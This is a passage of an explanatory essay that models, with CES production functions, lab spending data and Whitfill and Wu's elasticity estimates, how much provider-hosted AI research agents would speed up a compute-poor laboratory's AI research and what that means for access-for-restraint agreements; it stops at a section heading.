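# Compute as a limit on what research agents add to a recipient's AI research

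## The question and the inputs to AI research

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) requires both thinking and computer chips to test the resulting ideas. A researcher proposes a change to the way a model learns, writes the code, trains one model with the change and one without it, and compares them. People did all of the thinking for most of the field's history, but that has changed quickly. AI companies now leave most of their coding to their own models, as Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), and the models are taking on more of the remaining research work. One developer can therefore supply another with research labor over a network connection without also supplying chips for experiments. It is not obvious how much that labor is worth to a laboratory short of chips.

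Suppose a laboratory has several hundred good researchers but few chips. Its staff have more ideas than they can test, and a promising experiment may wait weeks for machine time. A foreign developer with far more chips then offers the laboratory unlimited use of its research agents, which are AI systems that plan, code, run and interpret AI experiments with little supervision. The agents run on the developer's chips, so they use none of the laboratory's. But the experiments they propose still have to run on the laboratory's own machines, and the offer adds no chips to those. How much faster would the laboratory's research go?

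In this case, the provider is the developer that hosts the model, and the recipient is the laboratory, though a recipient can also be a whole country. Provider-hosted agents run on the provider's chips, and the recipient uses them over a network. The recipient is compute-poor, meaning it has much less chip time for experiments per unit of thinking than the leading developers. The answer to the question is the uplift, which is the recipient's research output with access to the agents divided by its output without them. An uplift of 1 means the agents made no difference, and an uplift of 3 means the laboratory does in one year what would otherwise have taken it three.

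### How an idea reaches a finished model

Suppose a researcher at the laboratory suspects that a language model learns more mathematics if the mathematical texts come late in its training instead of being spread evenly through it. Working out the idea takes some reading and thought, and writing the code to reorder the texts takes a few days, or much less with an agent. All of this is cognitive labor, meaning the thinking, coding and analysis that go into AI research, whether people or AI systems do it.

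The researcher next runs a small test, training two small models, one on each ordering, and comparing their scores. This uses experiment compute, the time that a laboratory's chips spend testing research ideas, but a small test need not use much. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) presents a benchmark of research skill with eight research tasks on which an expert can make real progress with 40 hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a set of interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies, reports that coding time typically limits small experiments.

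If the new ordering does better in small models, the team still cannot be sure it works in large ones, because the effect may disappear at scale. Other effects appear only in large models. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns from the ratings. This may do nothing for OpenAI's early GPT-1 and GPT-2 models, though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. So the team repeats the test with larger models and far more experiment compute. In the extreme case, it needs a near-frontier experiment, which is informative only at close to the scale of the largest current models. Coding matters less at this stage, since the small runs have already exposed most of the bugs.

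Finally, someone decides that the new ordering is good enough for the laboratory's next main model. The run that produces that model uses training compute. Once the model is finished, it needs chips again every time someone uses it, and this is inference compute. A research agent is itself a finished model, so every hour it works uses inference compute. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company was using more than $600 of inference a day by mid-August 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. When a provider hosts an agent, the chips it runs on belong to the provider.

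| Stage of the idea | Main input | Who supplies it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing the change and writing the code | Cognitive labor | The recipient's staff and the provider's agents |
| Small test | Experiment compute, in small amounts | The recipient |
| Reading the result and choosing the next test | Cognitive labor | The recipient's staff and the provider's agents |
| Larger test | Experiment compute, in large amounts | The recipient |
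| Adoption in the main training run | Training compute | The recipient |

Experiments take up most of a developer's research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the other 90% to experiments, which include all training that did not directly shape a public product. The recipient is short of compute, the input that research uses most.

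Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the standard US catalogue of job tasks, breaks frontier AI research into more than sixty tasks in six phases. OpenAI uses the same scheme and names the phases decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Most of the computing happens in the "run" phase, and the other five are mainly thinking. But a count of tasks does not show which task is holding up the others, so it does not follow that agents can speed up five-sixths of research.

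In 2024, researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed for *Interviewing AI Researchers on Automation of AI R&D* described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which they formed hypotheses quickly but took much longer to implement the experiments. Agents have since removed much of that delay. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic says that producing the code and running the experiment now take almost no human time, though they may still require compute. Researchers still have to find the chips and choose which experiments are worth running on them. Anthropic sees a remaining human advantage in that choice.

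### Complements and substitutes

Whether more thinking can make up for fewer chips depends on whether the two are substitutes or complements. In a bakery, bakers and mixing machines are substitutes, meaning that more of one makes up for less of the other. Bakers can knead dough by hand, so if the mixer breaks down, the bakery can hire more of them and sell as much bread as before. But they can't bake bread by hand, so if the bakery has one oven and it is always full, hiring another baker adds no bread. Bakers and ovens are complements, because each is worth little without enough of the other.

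Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere in between. Good bakers pack the shelves tighter, throw out a failed batch after ten minutes instead of forty, and try a new recipe on a single roll before giving it the whole oven. They get more bread from the same oven, until it is full of good loaves all day and further skill makes no difference. Economists use a formula called the CES function to place a pair of inputs on this scale. Where cognitive labor and experiment compute fall on it is still disputed. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

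### Why governments would want to know

Some proposals would give a recipient the use of advanced models for its hospitals, industry and science in return for limits on its own AI development. Such an access-for-restraint agreement makes sense only if the access does not undo the restraint. Research agents complicate this, because a model that can write software for a hospital can also write training code for the recipient's next model.

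One reason people give for thinking it safe to provide a recipient with research agents is that the recipient is short of chips. If it cannot test more ideas than it does now, giving it more ideas concedes little. If agents can help it get more research out of the same chips, the provider may speed up the program that the agreement was supposed to hold back. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider international agreements against destabilizing AI development, and they describe the evidence as mixed on whether compute could hold back AI-driven progress. A negotiator should therefore not assume that a shortage of chips makes the access safe.

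### Two answers

The argument that chips cap the gain starts from the fact that machine learning is an empirical field. Reasoning alone can't settle whether the mathematical texts should come late; someone has to train the models. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out the rest of the argument before disputing it. Researchers can get more out of their chip time by improving their experiments, but once the experiments are as good as they can be, extra researchers add nothing. Ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last, and progress slows if the stock of chips is fixed.

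People inside the leading AI companies give some support to the view that compute limits research. One researcher Forethought interviewed said that a backlog of tasks was already waiting for compute, so abundant labor would not bring enormous speedups. OpenAI describes compute as "another gating factor for progress" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. These companies have some of the best-equipped laboratories in the world. A recipient with little compute starts with a longer backlog, and agents that propose a hundred more experiments a day would only add to it.

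The rival answer is that agents get more research out of each chip. They could save chip time by catching hidden bugs in experiments, dropping misguided questions, and stopping runs that would otherwise continue for days after the result is clear. They could also work out which tests give a reliable answer at a smaller scale, or focus on work that needs few chips, such as fine-tuning an existing model. Forethought's interviewees agreed that such gains exist but disagreed about their size. One thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed them up by 5%, while another thought it would speed them up tenfold.

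On the TasteVal tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best human expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much chip time as the best model to do equally well. The uncertainty is wide (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37), and every task was small enough for one chip. In *rTaste* (2026), however, agents were worse at judging experiments than at proposing them. They read a recent paper, proposed five inexpensive experiments, and forecast the outcome of each before any were run. Poor judgment is a serious weakness for a recipient with little compute, because each badly chosen experiment uses a larger share of its chip time.

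Another argument against a cap is that research needs experiments, and chips are only the means of running them. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A defender of the cap can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that these grow in size along with the largest models. The essay answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world has enough compute to run has fallen over the past ten years, yet progress in algorithms did not slow. This is a real difficulty for the cap, but less so for a recipient with a fixed stock of chips, because the world's stock grew throughout those ten years.

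*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines a laboratory with the same total compute as today's leaders but fewer researchers and much less time. It argues that anyone who expects this laboratory to make far less progress should expect one with many fast automated researchers to make correspondingly more. Chan and colleagues argue similarly that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast. The inference is weaker than it looks. A bakery that loses nine of its ten bakers will sell much less bread, but this does not show that it would sell more if it hired ninety extra, and a laboratory that would slow down with fewer researchers may likewise not speed up with more.

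Chips can cap the gain from agents even as agents make each chip more valuable, as the Forethought interviews illustrate. The interviewers asked five researchers what would happen with 900 times as much cognitive labor if chips for experiments and training grew at their usual rate and the chips to run the AI workers were supplied on top. Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. They guessed that progress would go somewhere between 2 and 20 times faster, which is a large acceleration but a small fraction of 900. The lowest answer was three years of progress in two, and the highest was sixty years in three. The researchers made these guesses in March 2024, before agents could do much research, and were considering companies with plenty of chips. A recipient with few chips might gain less.

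Suppose the recipient laboratory's chips allow 100 informative experiments a month. If agents halve the chip time needed per experiment, the laboratory can run 200, an uplift of 2 from this source. Adding more agents after that doesn't increase the uplift unless they find another way to save chip time. The provider's own researchers use the same agents and may well get the same doubling, so an uplift of 2 doesn't necessarily bring the recipient any closer to the frontier.

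## How to model labor and compute as joint inputs

Most laboratories probably face a softer limit than the one with 100 experiments a month. Extra thinking usually keeps adding something, but less each time, and the uplift depends on how quickly these gains shrink. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function quantifies this.

### The formula

Let L stand for cognitive labor, K for experiment compute, and Y for research output, meaning the progress a laboratory makes in a given period. Then

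Y = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on labor. The number ρ (rho), which can take any value up to 1, sets how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a ρ of −0.4 gives a σ of 0.71 and a ρ of 0.5 gives a σ of 2. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the same function in terms of σ. σ is approximately the percentage by which a cost-minimizing laboratory will increase its compute per unit of labor if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of chip time.

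If α is 0.5 and a leading developer's labor (L) and compute (K) are both set to 1, its output is also 1. Suppose its labor then rises tenfold while its compute stays at 1, with ρ at −0.4. First, 10^−0.4 is 0.398. Second, the average of 0.398 (labor) and 1 (compute) is 0.699. Third, 0.699 raised to the power 1/ρ, or −2.5, is 2.45, so ten times the labor gives about 2.45 times the output.

The function becomes simpler at some values of ρ. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, σ approaches 0 and output becomes the smaller of L and K. Economists call this case fixed proportions, as in the bakery with one full oven. When ρ is 0, σ is 1 and the function becomes Y = L^α K^(1−α), known as Cobb-Douglas. Each doubling of labor then raises output by the same percentage, however scarce chips are. When ρ is 1, σ is infinite and output is the weighted sum αL + (1 − α)K, so the inputs are perfect substitutes,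 like kneading dough by hand and by machine.

Doubling both inputs doubles output, whatever ρ is, so the uplift depends only on the ratio of compute to labor. A small laboratory with a tenth of the leader's chips and a tenth of its researchers has the same ratio as the leader, so it is not compute-poor, and ten times the labor raises its output by the same proportion as the leader's.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* treats Y as the pace of software progress. Whitfill and Wu treat it as research effort, which they raise to a power λ of at most 1 to get progress, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 0.7, 1.6 times the effort would yield only 1.4 times the progress. The calculations below treat Y as the pace of progress, which favors the agents because it leaves out this duplication.

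### The ceiling on output

Suppose labor grows without limit while compute stays where it is. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as L grows. At ρ = −0.4 it is 0.40 for ten units of labor and 0.06 for a thousand, and eventually it vanishes. Only the compute term remains:

Y(max) = ((1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ) = (1 − α)^(1/ρ) × K

With α at 0.5 and K at 1, the ceiling on output is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 times the starting output at ρ = −0.2 and about 5.7 times at ρ = −0.4. Adding researchers or making them faster cannot raise the laboratory's output above this ceiling, but adding chips raises the ceiling itself, which is proportional to K. When ρ is zero or positive, there is no ceiling.

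The figure of −0.4 comes from outside AI. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* noted that nobody had a good estimate for AI research, so it used an elasticity of 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 study of labor and capital in US manufacturing. That corresponds to a ρ of −0.43, which later writers round to −0.4. The rounding matters a little because it raises the ceiling from 5.0 to 5.7.

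*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling anywhere from about 2 to about 100. The essay argues that a ceiling below 10 is implausible, given everything that abundant labor could do to improve experiments, and settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. The guesses that Forethought collected, mostly between 2 and 20 times faster progress, are compatible with almost every value of ρ in dispute. For a developer that starts in balance, 900 times the labor gives 2.0 times the output at ρ = −1, 4.8 at −0.4, 10 at −0.2 and 20 at about −0.07.

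Relying on the ceiling at all is also a problem. According to the essay, economists typically estimate ρ where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, and nobody has tested the function over several orders of magnitude. Economists use it partly because it is mathematically convenient. For the leading developer, ten times the labor gives 2.4 times the output at ρ = −0.4, 2.8 times at −0.2 and 3.2 times under Cobb-Douglas. These results are fairly close, but the ceiling is 5.7 times at ρ = −0.4 and 32 times at −0.2, and Cobb-Douglas has none. The function is a better guide to a tenfold increase in labor than to an unlimited one, though even a tenfold increase is well outside the tested range.

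### A recipient with a tenth of the compute

The published calculations all start from a leading developer with plenty of both labor and compute, but an access agreement concerns a recipient other than that developer. For example, a recipient with as much cognitive labor as the leader but a tenth of the experiment compute would have L = 1 and K = 0.1, with α still at 0.5.

At ρ = −0.4, the recipient's compute term is 0.1^−0.4, or 2.51. The average of 1 and 2.51 is 1.756, and raising that to the power −2.5 gives an output of 0.245. With a tenth of the leader's compute, the recipient therefore produces about a quarter of the leader's output. If a provider then supplies agents that raise the recipient's labor to 10, the labor term falls to 0.398, the average falls to 1.455, and output rises to 0.392. The uplift is 0.392 divided by 0.245, or 1.6.

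With unlimited labor, the recipient's output would approach 0.1 × 5.66, or 0.566, which is 2.3 times its starting level. The first tenfold increase in labor delivers nearly half of the most the agents could add. Output then approaches the limit slowly as labor grows, with an uplift of 2.0 at a hundred times the original labor and 2.2 at a thousand times.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of ρ. It gives the uplift from ten times the labor and the limit with unlimited labor.

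| ρ | σ | Recipient's uplift | Recipient's limit | Leading developer's uplift | Leading developer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (fixed proportions) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.2 | 11.5 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2 | none | 3.2 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.0 | none | 4.3 | none |
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | ∞ | 9.2 | none | 5.5 | none |

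The recipient gains less than the leader from added labor if the elasticity of substitution is below 1, and more if it is above 1. When the inputs are complements, the recipient's shortage of chips limits what extra labor can add. At ρ = −0.4, a 1% increase in labor raises the recipient's output by 0.28%, compared with 0.5% for the leader. When the inputs are substitutes, the recipient already does most of its research with labor, so adding labor has a larger effect. At σ = 2, a 1% increase in labor raises its output by 0.76%. Under Cobb-Douglas, the ratio of compute to labor makes no difference, and both laboratories gain by a factor of 3.2.

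This undercuts the argument that a shortage of chips makes a recipient safe to supply. That argument holds only if σ is below 1. If σ is 2, a shortage of compute makes the agents more valuable to the recipient than to the provider. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1, depending on how they count compute.

The provider will normally use the agents too. At ρ = −0.4, the provider starts with 4.1 times the recipient's output, and its lead grows to 6.2 times if both multiply their labor by ten. Under Cobb-Douglas, the lead stays at 3.2 times, and at σ = 2 it shrinks from 2.3 times to 1.4. Two negotiators reading the same row of the table could therefore disagree about whether to offer access if one cares about the recipient's distance from the frontier and the other about its absolute speed.

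The tenfold increase in labor is a round number chosen for illustration. The labor agents supply depends on how many run and how good they are. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring it as the inference compute the agents use, multiplied by their capability raised to some power. A tenfold increase could therefore mean many more agents like today's or a smaller number of better ones.

### What another chip is worth

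A capped gain sounds reassuring, but the labor that produces it also makes the recipient's chips more productive. The extra output from a little more compute, with labor fixed, is the derivative of Y with respect to K:

dY/dK = (1 − α)(Y/K)^(1−ρ)

If labor rises while K and α stay the same, only Y changes on the right-hand side. The value of an additional chip is therefore multiplied by the uplift raised to the power 1 − ρ. At ρ = −0.4, the recipient's uplift is 1.6, so the multiplier is 1.6^1.4, or about 1.9. The agents raise the recipient's research output by 60% and nearly double the research value of the next chip it obtains.

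Without agents, doubling the recipient's compute from 0.1 to 0.2 raises its output from 0.245 to 0.394, a gain of about 0.15, which is as much as it would get from ten times the labor. With the agents in place, the same doubling raises output from 0.392 to 0.704, a gain of about 0.31. The agents and extra chips together give an uplift of 2.9, which is more than any amount of labor could achieve on the original chips.

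The recipient therefore has a stronger reason to buy, build or smuggle chips after it gets the agents than before. The limit of 2.3 holds only while its compute stays at 0.1, so a provider that relies on the limit is also relying on export controls, or whatever else restricts the recipient's compute, to keep working despite the stronger incentive.

Agents could also raise K without new hardware. If they halve the chip time that each experiment needs, this has the same effect in the formula as doubling the recipient's compute, and the uplift is again 2.9. How much agents reduce chip time has to be measured.

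The value of a chip also rises when the inputs are substitutes, but by less than output does. At σ = 2, the recipient's output rises by a factor of 7.0 and the value of its next chip rises by a factor of 2.6. When the inputs are complements, output rises only a little and the value of a chip rises by more.

### Where the calculation starts

Everything so far assumes that the leading developer is in balance, with a 1% increase in either input raising its output by 0.5%. That assumption does much of the work. A more general formula makes it visible. Let s be the percentage by which output rises when labor rises by 1%, and multiply labor by m. Then

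uplift = (s × m^ρ + 1 − s)^(1/ρ)

and, when ρ is negative, the ceiling is (1 − s)^(1/ρ). The weight α and the units of L and K have dropped out. What remains is ρ and s, and s describes a particular laboratory at a particular time.

A critic replied to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* with a thought experiment about a world that has today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than an ordinary AI company employee. Someone in Bob's world could set labor (L) and compute (K) to 1, take ρ = −0.4, and conclude that even billions of brilliant researchers would speed up progress only 5.7 times. This is absurd, because actual AI companies are far more than 5.7 times as productive as Bob. The function is symmetric in L and K, so the argument also works in reverse. In a world with today's researchers whose only computer is a man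 with an abacus, the same reasoning would imply that modern chips could speed up research only 5.7 times.

Neither world is in balance. Bob can't use the chips he already has, so nearly all of his gains would come from labor, and s is close to 1. If a real developer with 1,000 staff is in balance, Bob has a ten-thousandth of its labor. At ρ = −0.4, the function implies that the developer works about 1,900 times as fast as Bob, and that Bob's ceiling is about 10,600 times his current pace. In the abacus world, s is close to 0, and nobody would pay for another researcher. AI companies today pay very high salaries for the best researchers, and those researchers keep asking for more chips, which suggests that both inputs still have value.

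The historical version of the objection is harder to answer than the one about Bob. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, note that the compute used in research grew more than ten-millionfold between AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, and 2025. Research labor grew much less. Suppose it grew a thousandfold, so that compute per unit of labor rose ten-thousandfold. If developers are in balance now and ρ is −0.4, then ten times as many researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by about 4%. If the field was instead in balance in 2012, then with the same ρ, today's developers are so short of labor that their ceiling is around 10,600. Both results are hard to believe, and it would be a strange coincidence if the balance had arrived just as people began to ask about it.

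One way to keep using the function is to redefine K. In their second model, Whitfill and Wu replace compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. They divide its research compute by the compute of its main training run, then multiply by a factor for how well results carry over from smaller tests. If tests at a thousandth of full size are informative, that factor is 1,000. Training runs have grown at least as fast as research compute, so this version of K has hardly risen. If effective labor rose about tenfold over the same decade, after allowing for duplicated work, a developer that began in balance would now have an s of 0.28. More labor would still help, but experiments would be the tighter constraint, which is roughly what researchers describe. This version also explains why AI companies still spend so heavily on chips. If raw compute and labor were complements,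 compute's share of the budget should have fallen as chips got cheaper.

When experiments are counted this way, a recipient's K, and so whether it is compute-poor, depends on the size of the model it is trying to build. If it tries to match the frontier, its K falls each time frontier models grow, even if it keeps all its chips. A recipient aiming for smaller models can run many more informative experiments on the same hardware.

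In a thought experiment, Greenblatt and Lifland compare an ordinary AI company with two others. SlowCorp has the same compute as the ordinary company but a fiftieth of the working time, a fifth of the staff and nobody above the median in ability. AutomatedCorp is its opposite, with fifty times the working time, fifty times the staff and only world-class researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that the ordinary company is at least 10 times as fast as SlowCorp, and that AutomatedCorp is about 20 times as fast as the ordinary company. The function instead makes the ordinary company 57 times as fast as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp only 5.1 times as fast as the ordinary company, if the ordinary company is in balance, ρ is −0.4, and labor is simply working time multiplied by headcount.

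Such lopsidedness isn't absurd in itself, as the bakery with too few or too many bakers shows. AI companies may be in the same position if they have adjusted their hiring to suit their chips. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, partly because the field has kept advancing through huge changes in compute, and partly because companies can't buy much faster or much better people at any price. They also imagine aliens who think fifty times more slowly than humans and have just as many chips. The aliens could use the same argument to conclude that human-speed researchers would barely help them.

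A defender of the ceiling can reasonably reply that the aliens would have idle chips and would not ask for more, whereas human researchers do. This may not be entirely true of the aliens, though. Even with little thought, they could use extra chips to search automatically through thousands of model designs or to run every test at full size.

A laboratory's accounts can help to measure s, whereas choosing a convenient starting point can't settle the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company minimizes its costs, the share of its research budget that goes to an input equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. If the last dollar spent on chips bought more research than the last dollar spent on staff, the company would move money to chips until the two were equal. Even if a company misjudges this balance, its spending shows what it believes each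 input is worth.

Epoch AI compiled spending figures for Anthropic and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.9 billion on staff. MiniMax spent $142 million on compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of that year, and Z.ai spent $183 million on compute and $72 million on staff in the first half. The table sets s to staff's share of combined spending on staff and compute, and sets ρ to −0.4.

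| Laboratory | Staff share (s) | Uplift from ten times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer in the example | 50% | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| Anthropic | 41% | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Recipient in the example | 28% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Z.ai | 28% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| MiniMax | 25% | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The two Chinese companies' spending shares are close to the invented recipient's. That does not mean they have a tenth of Anthropic's compute per researcher, since local wages and chip prices also affect the shares. The figures are also rough because the staff totals include people who do no research, and Anthropic's includes all its expenses other than compute. The compute totals include final training runs, although these are the smaller part (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Still, none of the three companies looks short of labor in the way Bob is.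 Judging by their spending, the assumption that labor and compute are balanced would, if anything, overstate what the agents add.

For a recipient under export controls, spending understates how much compute matters. The recipient would like to move money from staff to chips but can't, so its last dollar of compute is worth more than its last dollar of wages. If Z.ai's last dollar of compute buys twice as much research as its last dollar of staff, its s is 0.16 instead of 0.28, and its ceiling at ρ = −0.4 falls from 2.3 to 1.6.

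## Estimating how far labor can replace compute

A laboratory's accounts show how it divides its budget at one moment, which gives a rough value for s. The same division is compatible with any σ, so estimating σ requires observing how laboratories respond when prices change.

Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of chip time. A cost-minimizing laboratory will lean more on chips, but how much more depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, it will buy 41% more chip time per employee, and staff will take up a larger share of its budget than before. If σ is 1, it will buy twice as much, and the shares will stay the same. If σ is 2, it will buy four times as much, and the staff share will shrink. In logarithms, the relationship is a straight line:

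ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

Here K is experiment compute, H is the number of staff, w is pay per employee, and r is the price of a unit of compute. σ is the slope of the line that best fits data on several laboratories over several years.

### Four laboratories, 2014 to 2024

Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. The data run to 2024 and start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. They gave each laboratory its own constant so that lasting differences in productivity between laboratories would not affect the slope. They also assumed that people did all the cognitive labor, which is reasonable for the years before 2024.

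Few of the numbers are direct records. The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include sales and operations staff. Financial statements give reliable pay figures for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu estimated the other pay figures from job postings, salary websites and news reports, assuming salary makes up 40% of total pay. They priced compute at the rental rate of the chips each laboratory was probably using in a given year.

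Experiment compute is the least reliable data series. Whitfill and Wu took Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute behind each laboratory's notable models and divided them by three because, according to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year.

The ratio itself is doubtful. The estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 implies a ratio of nine to one in favor of experiments, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. If the true ratio had always been nine to one, the slope would be unaffected, because multiplying every K by the same number only moves the line up. But if the ratio changed over the decade, the slope is wrong, and these data cannot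 show whether it did.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 when K is raw compute. Labor and compute would then be strong substitutes, so a recipient short of chips would gain a great deal from agents.

They then replace compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that a laboratory can run, which falls as its main models grow. This adds the logarithm of training compute to the right-hand side of the equation, with a coefficient of 1 − σ. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, labor and experiments would be perfect complements, so extra labor would add nothing without extra experiments.

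The table gives both versions of the estimate under several checks, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors. The intervals allow for errors in the underlying data, except in the last row.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (1.30 to 3.87) | −0.10 (−0.92 to 0.72) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.25 to 2.73) | −0.77 (−1.88 to 0.34) |
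| Without 2024 | 2.64 (1.76 to 3.52) | −0.13 (−0.95 to 0.69) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.71 to 3.88) | −0.01 (−0.83 to 0.82) |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.13) | −0.13 (−0.43 to 0.18) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (2.16 to 3.37) | 0.13 (−0.63 to 0.88) |

### Why one assumption reverses the answer

A hypothetical example shows how the same behavior can produce both results. Suppose that over some period the price of chip time halves, pay stays the same, the company's main training run grows tenfold, and its experiment compute per employee grows sixfold.

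The price of raw compute halved, and the company responded by buying six times as much per employee. That is a very strong response to a modest price change, and it gives a σ of 2.6. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose fivefold, because each one now needs ten times the compute at half the price. The company runs 40% fewer of these experiments per employee, which is a weak response to such a large change, so σ measured in experiments is about 0.3.

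Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both versions. The raw-compute version uses better data. But if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the slope, and instead the slope fell from 2.58 to about zero. This test is weaker than it looks, because experiment compute in these data is training compute divided by three. Adding training compute therefore puts the same series on both sides of the equation, which might well have changed the slope whichever version was right.

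The one-third shortcut is a bigger problem for the near-frontier version. The number of near-frontier experiments depends on the ratio of experiment compute to training compute. That ratio is always a third in these data, so the input that is supposed to limit research never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong.

It also makes a σ of zero hard to believe. If extra staff were useless without more experiments, a laboratory that could run only a fixed number of experiments would have no reason to hire. Yet headcounts at Anthropic and OpenAI grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024, according to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of Whitfill and Wu's own data.

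A rough calculation from growth rates gives a more plausible figure. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year. If chip time also gets a third cheaper each year and pay is flat, the price of a full-size experiment triples annually. A laboratory that doubles or triples its staff each year while running the same number of experiments is behaving as if σ were between 0.6 and 1.0. If its staff grew by only 50% a year, σ would be about 0.4. The calculation is crude, partly because many of the new staff worked on products, but it suggests that labor can replace some experiments even if their size must grow with that of frontier models.

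### Objections to the estimates

Better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments on models of a given ability, which complicates the raw-compute version. In one check, Whitfill and Wu treat this as a fall in the price of compute, with efficiency doubling every eight months. The raw-compute estimate then drops from 2.58 to below 1, at 0.89, although they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar.

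However, the check adjusts only the price. If better algorithms make compute cheaper, they also give the laboratory more of it, so K should rise too. If every series is assumed to grow steadily, adjusting both the price and K brings σ back up to about 1.5. The near-frontier version avoids this problem because better algorithms make experiments and full training runs more efficient by the same proportion.

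The sample is also very small, with 27 observations, 11 of them from DeepMind. DeepMind's data alone give similar results, but this is weak confirmation because the one-third ratio applies to DeepMind as well. Chips became cheaper relative to staff for every laboratory over the period, so the data show something close to a single long trend, and anything else that changed along with it could be responsible for the slope.

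One such possibility is that researchers became more productive, which could raise both their pay and the compute each of them used. This would look like substitution even if there were none. To guard against it, Whitfill and Wu use local wages for skilled workers as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects researchers' pay but should not otherwise affect how a laboratory does research. The results barely change, though for near-frontier experiments the instrument is borderline weak by the usual statistical test.

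Pay in equity raises a similar problem. Whitfill and Wu point out that their 40% figure for salary doesn't matter if the true share was constant. But if equity became a larger part of pay as AI companies' valuations rose enormously, pay per employee rose faster than the data show, and the true σ for raw compute is lower than 2.58.

The method also assumes that laboratories can freely adjust their staff and chips. One critic doubted this, guessing that Anthropic would produce 1.5 times as much research with twice the researchers but only 1.18 times as much with twice the chips, even though it spends more on chips. If labor and compute followed the Cobb-Douglas formula and the company minimized its costs, its spending on each would match those gains. The critic calculated that the ratio of its spending was off by a factor of nine. Whitfill replied that OpenAI's salary bill in 2024 was about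 70% of its research compute bill, which would shrink the gap to less than a factor of four. But he accepted that a company that cannot hire fast enough, or that gets bulk discounts on chips, will not respond to prices as the equation assumes. He suggested including the previous year's headcount in the regression, which would deal with part of the problem.

σ may also have changed over time, as Whitfill agreed when critics raised it. The raw-compute estimate is lower from 2020 onward, at 1.49, but the interval is too wide to establish a decline. A falling σ would matter for agents, because research could speed up at first and then stall as chips became the tighter limit.

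Another objection is more specific to agents. Whitfill and Wu count every employee as the same, and in those years a company could hire more people but not people who thought ten times faster. Even if adding people replaces little compute, adding speed or skill might replace more. Whitfill accepts this too. The estimates are therefore more informative about the effect of adding agents than about the effect of making them faster or more skilled.

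### The figure from manufacturing

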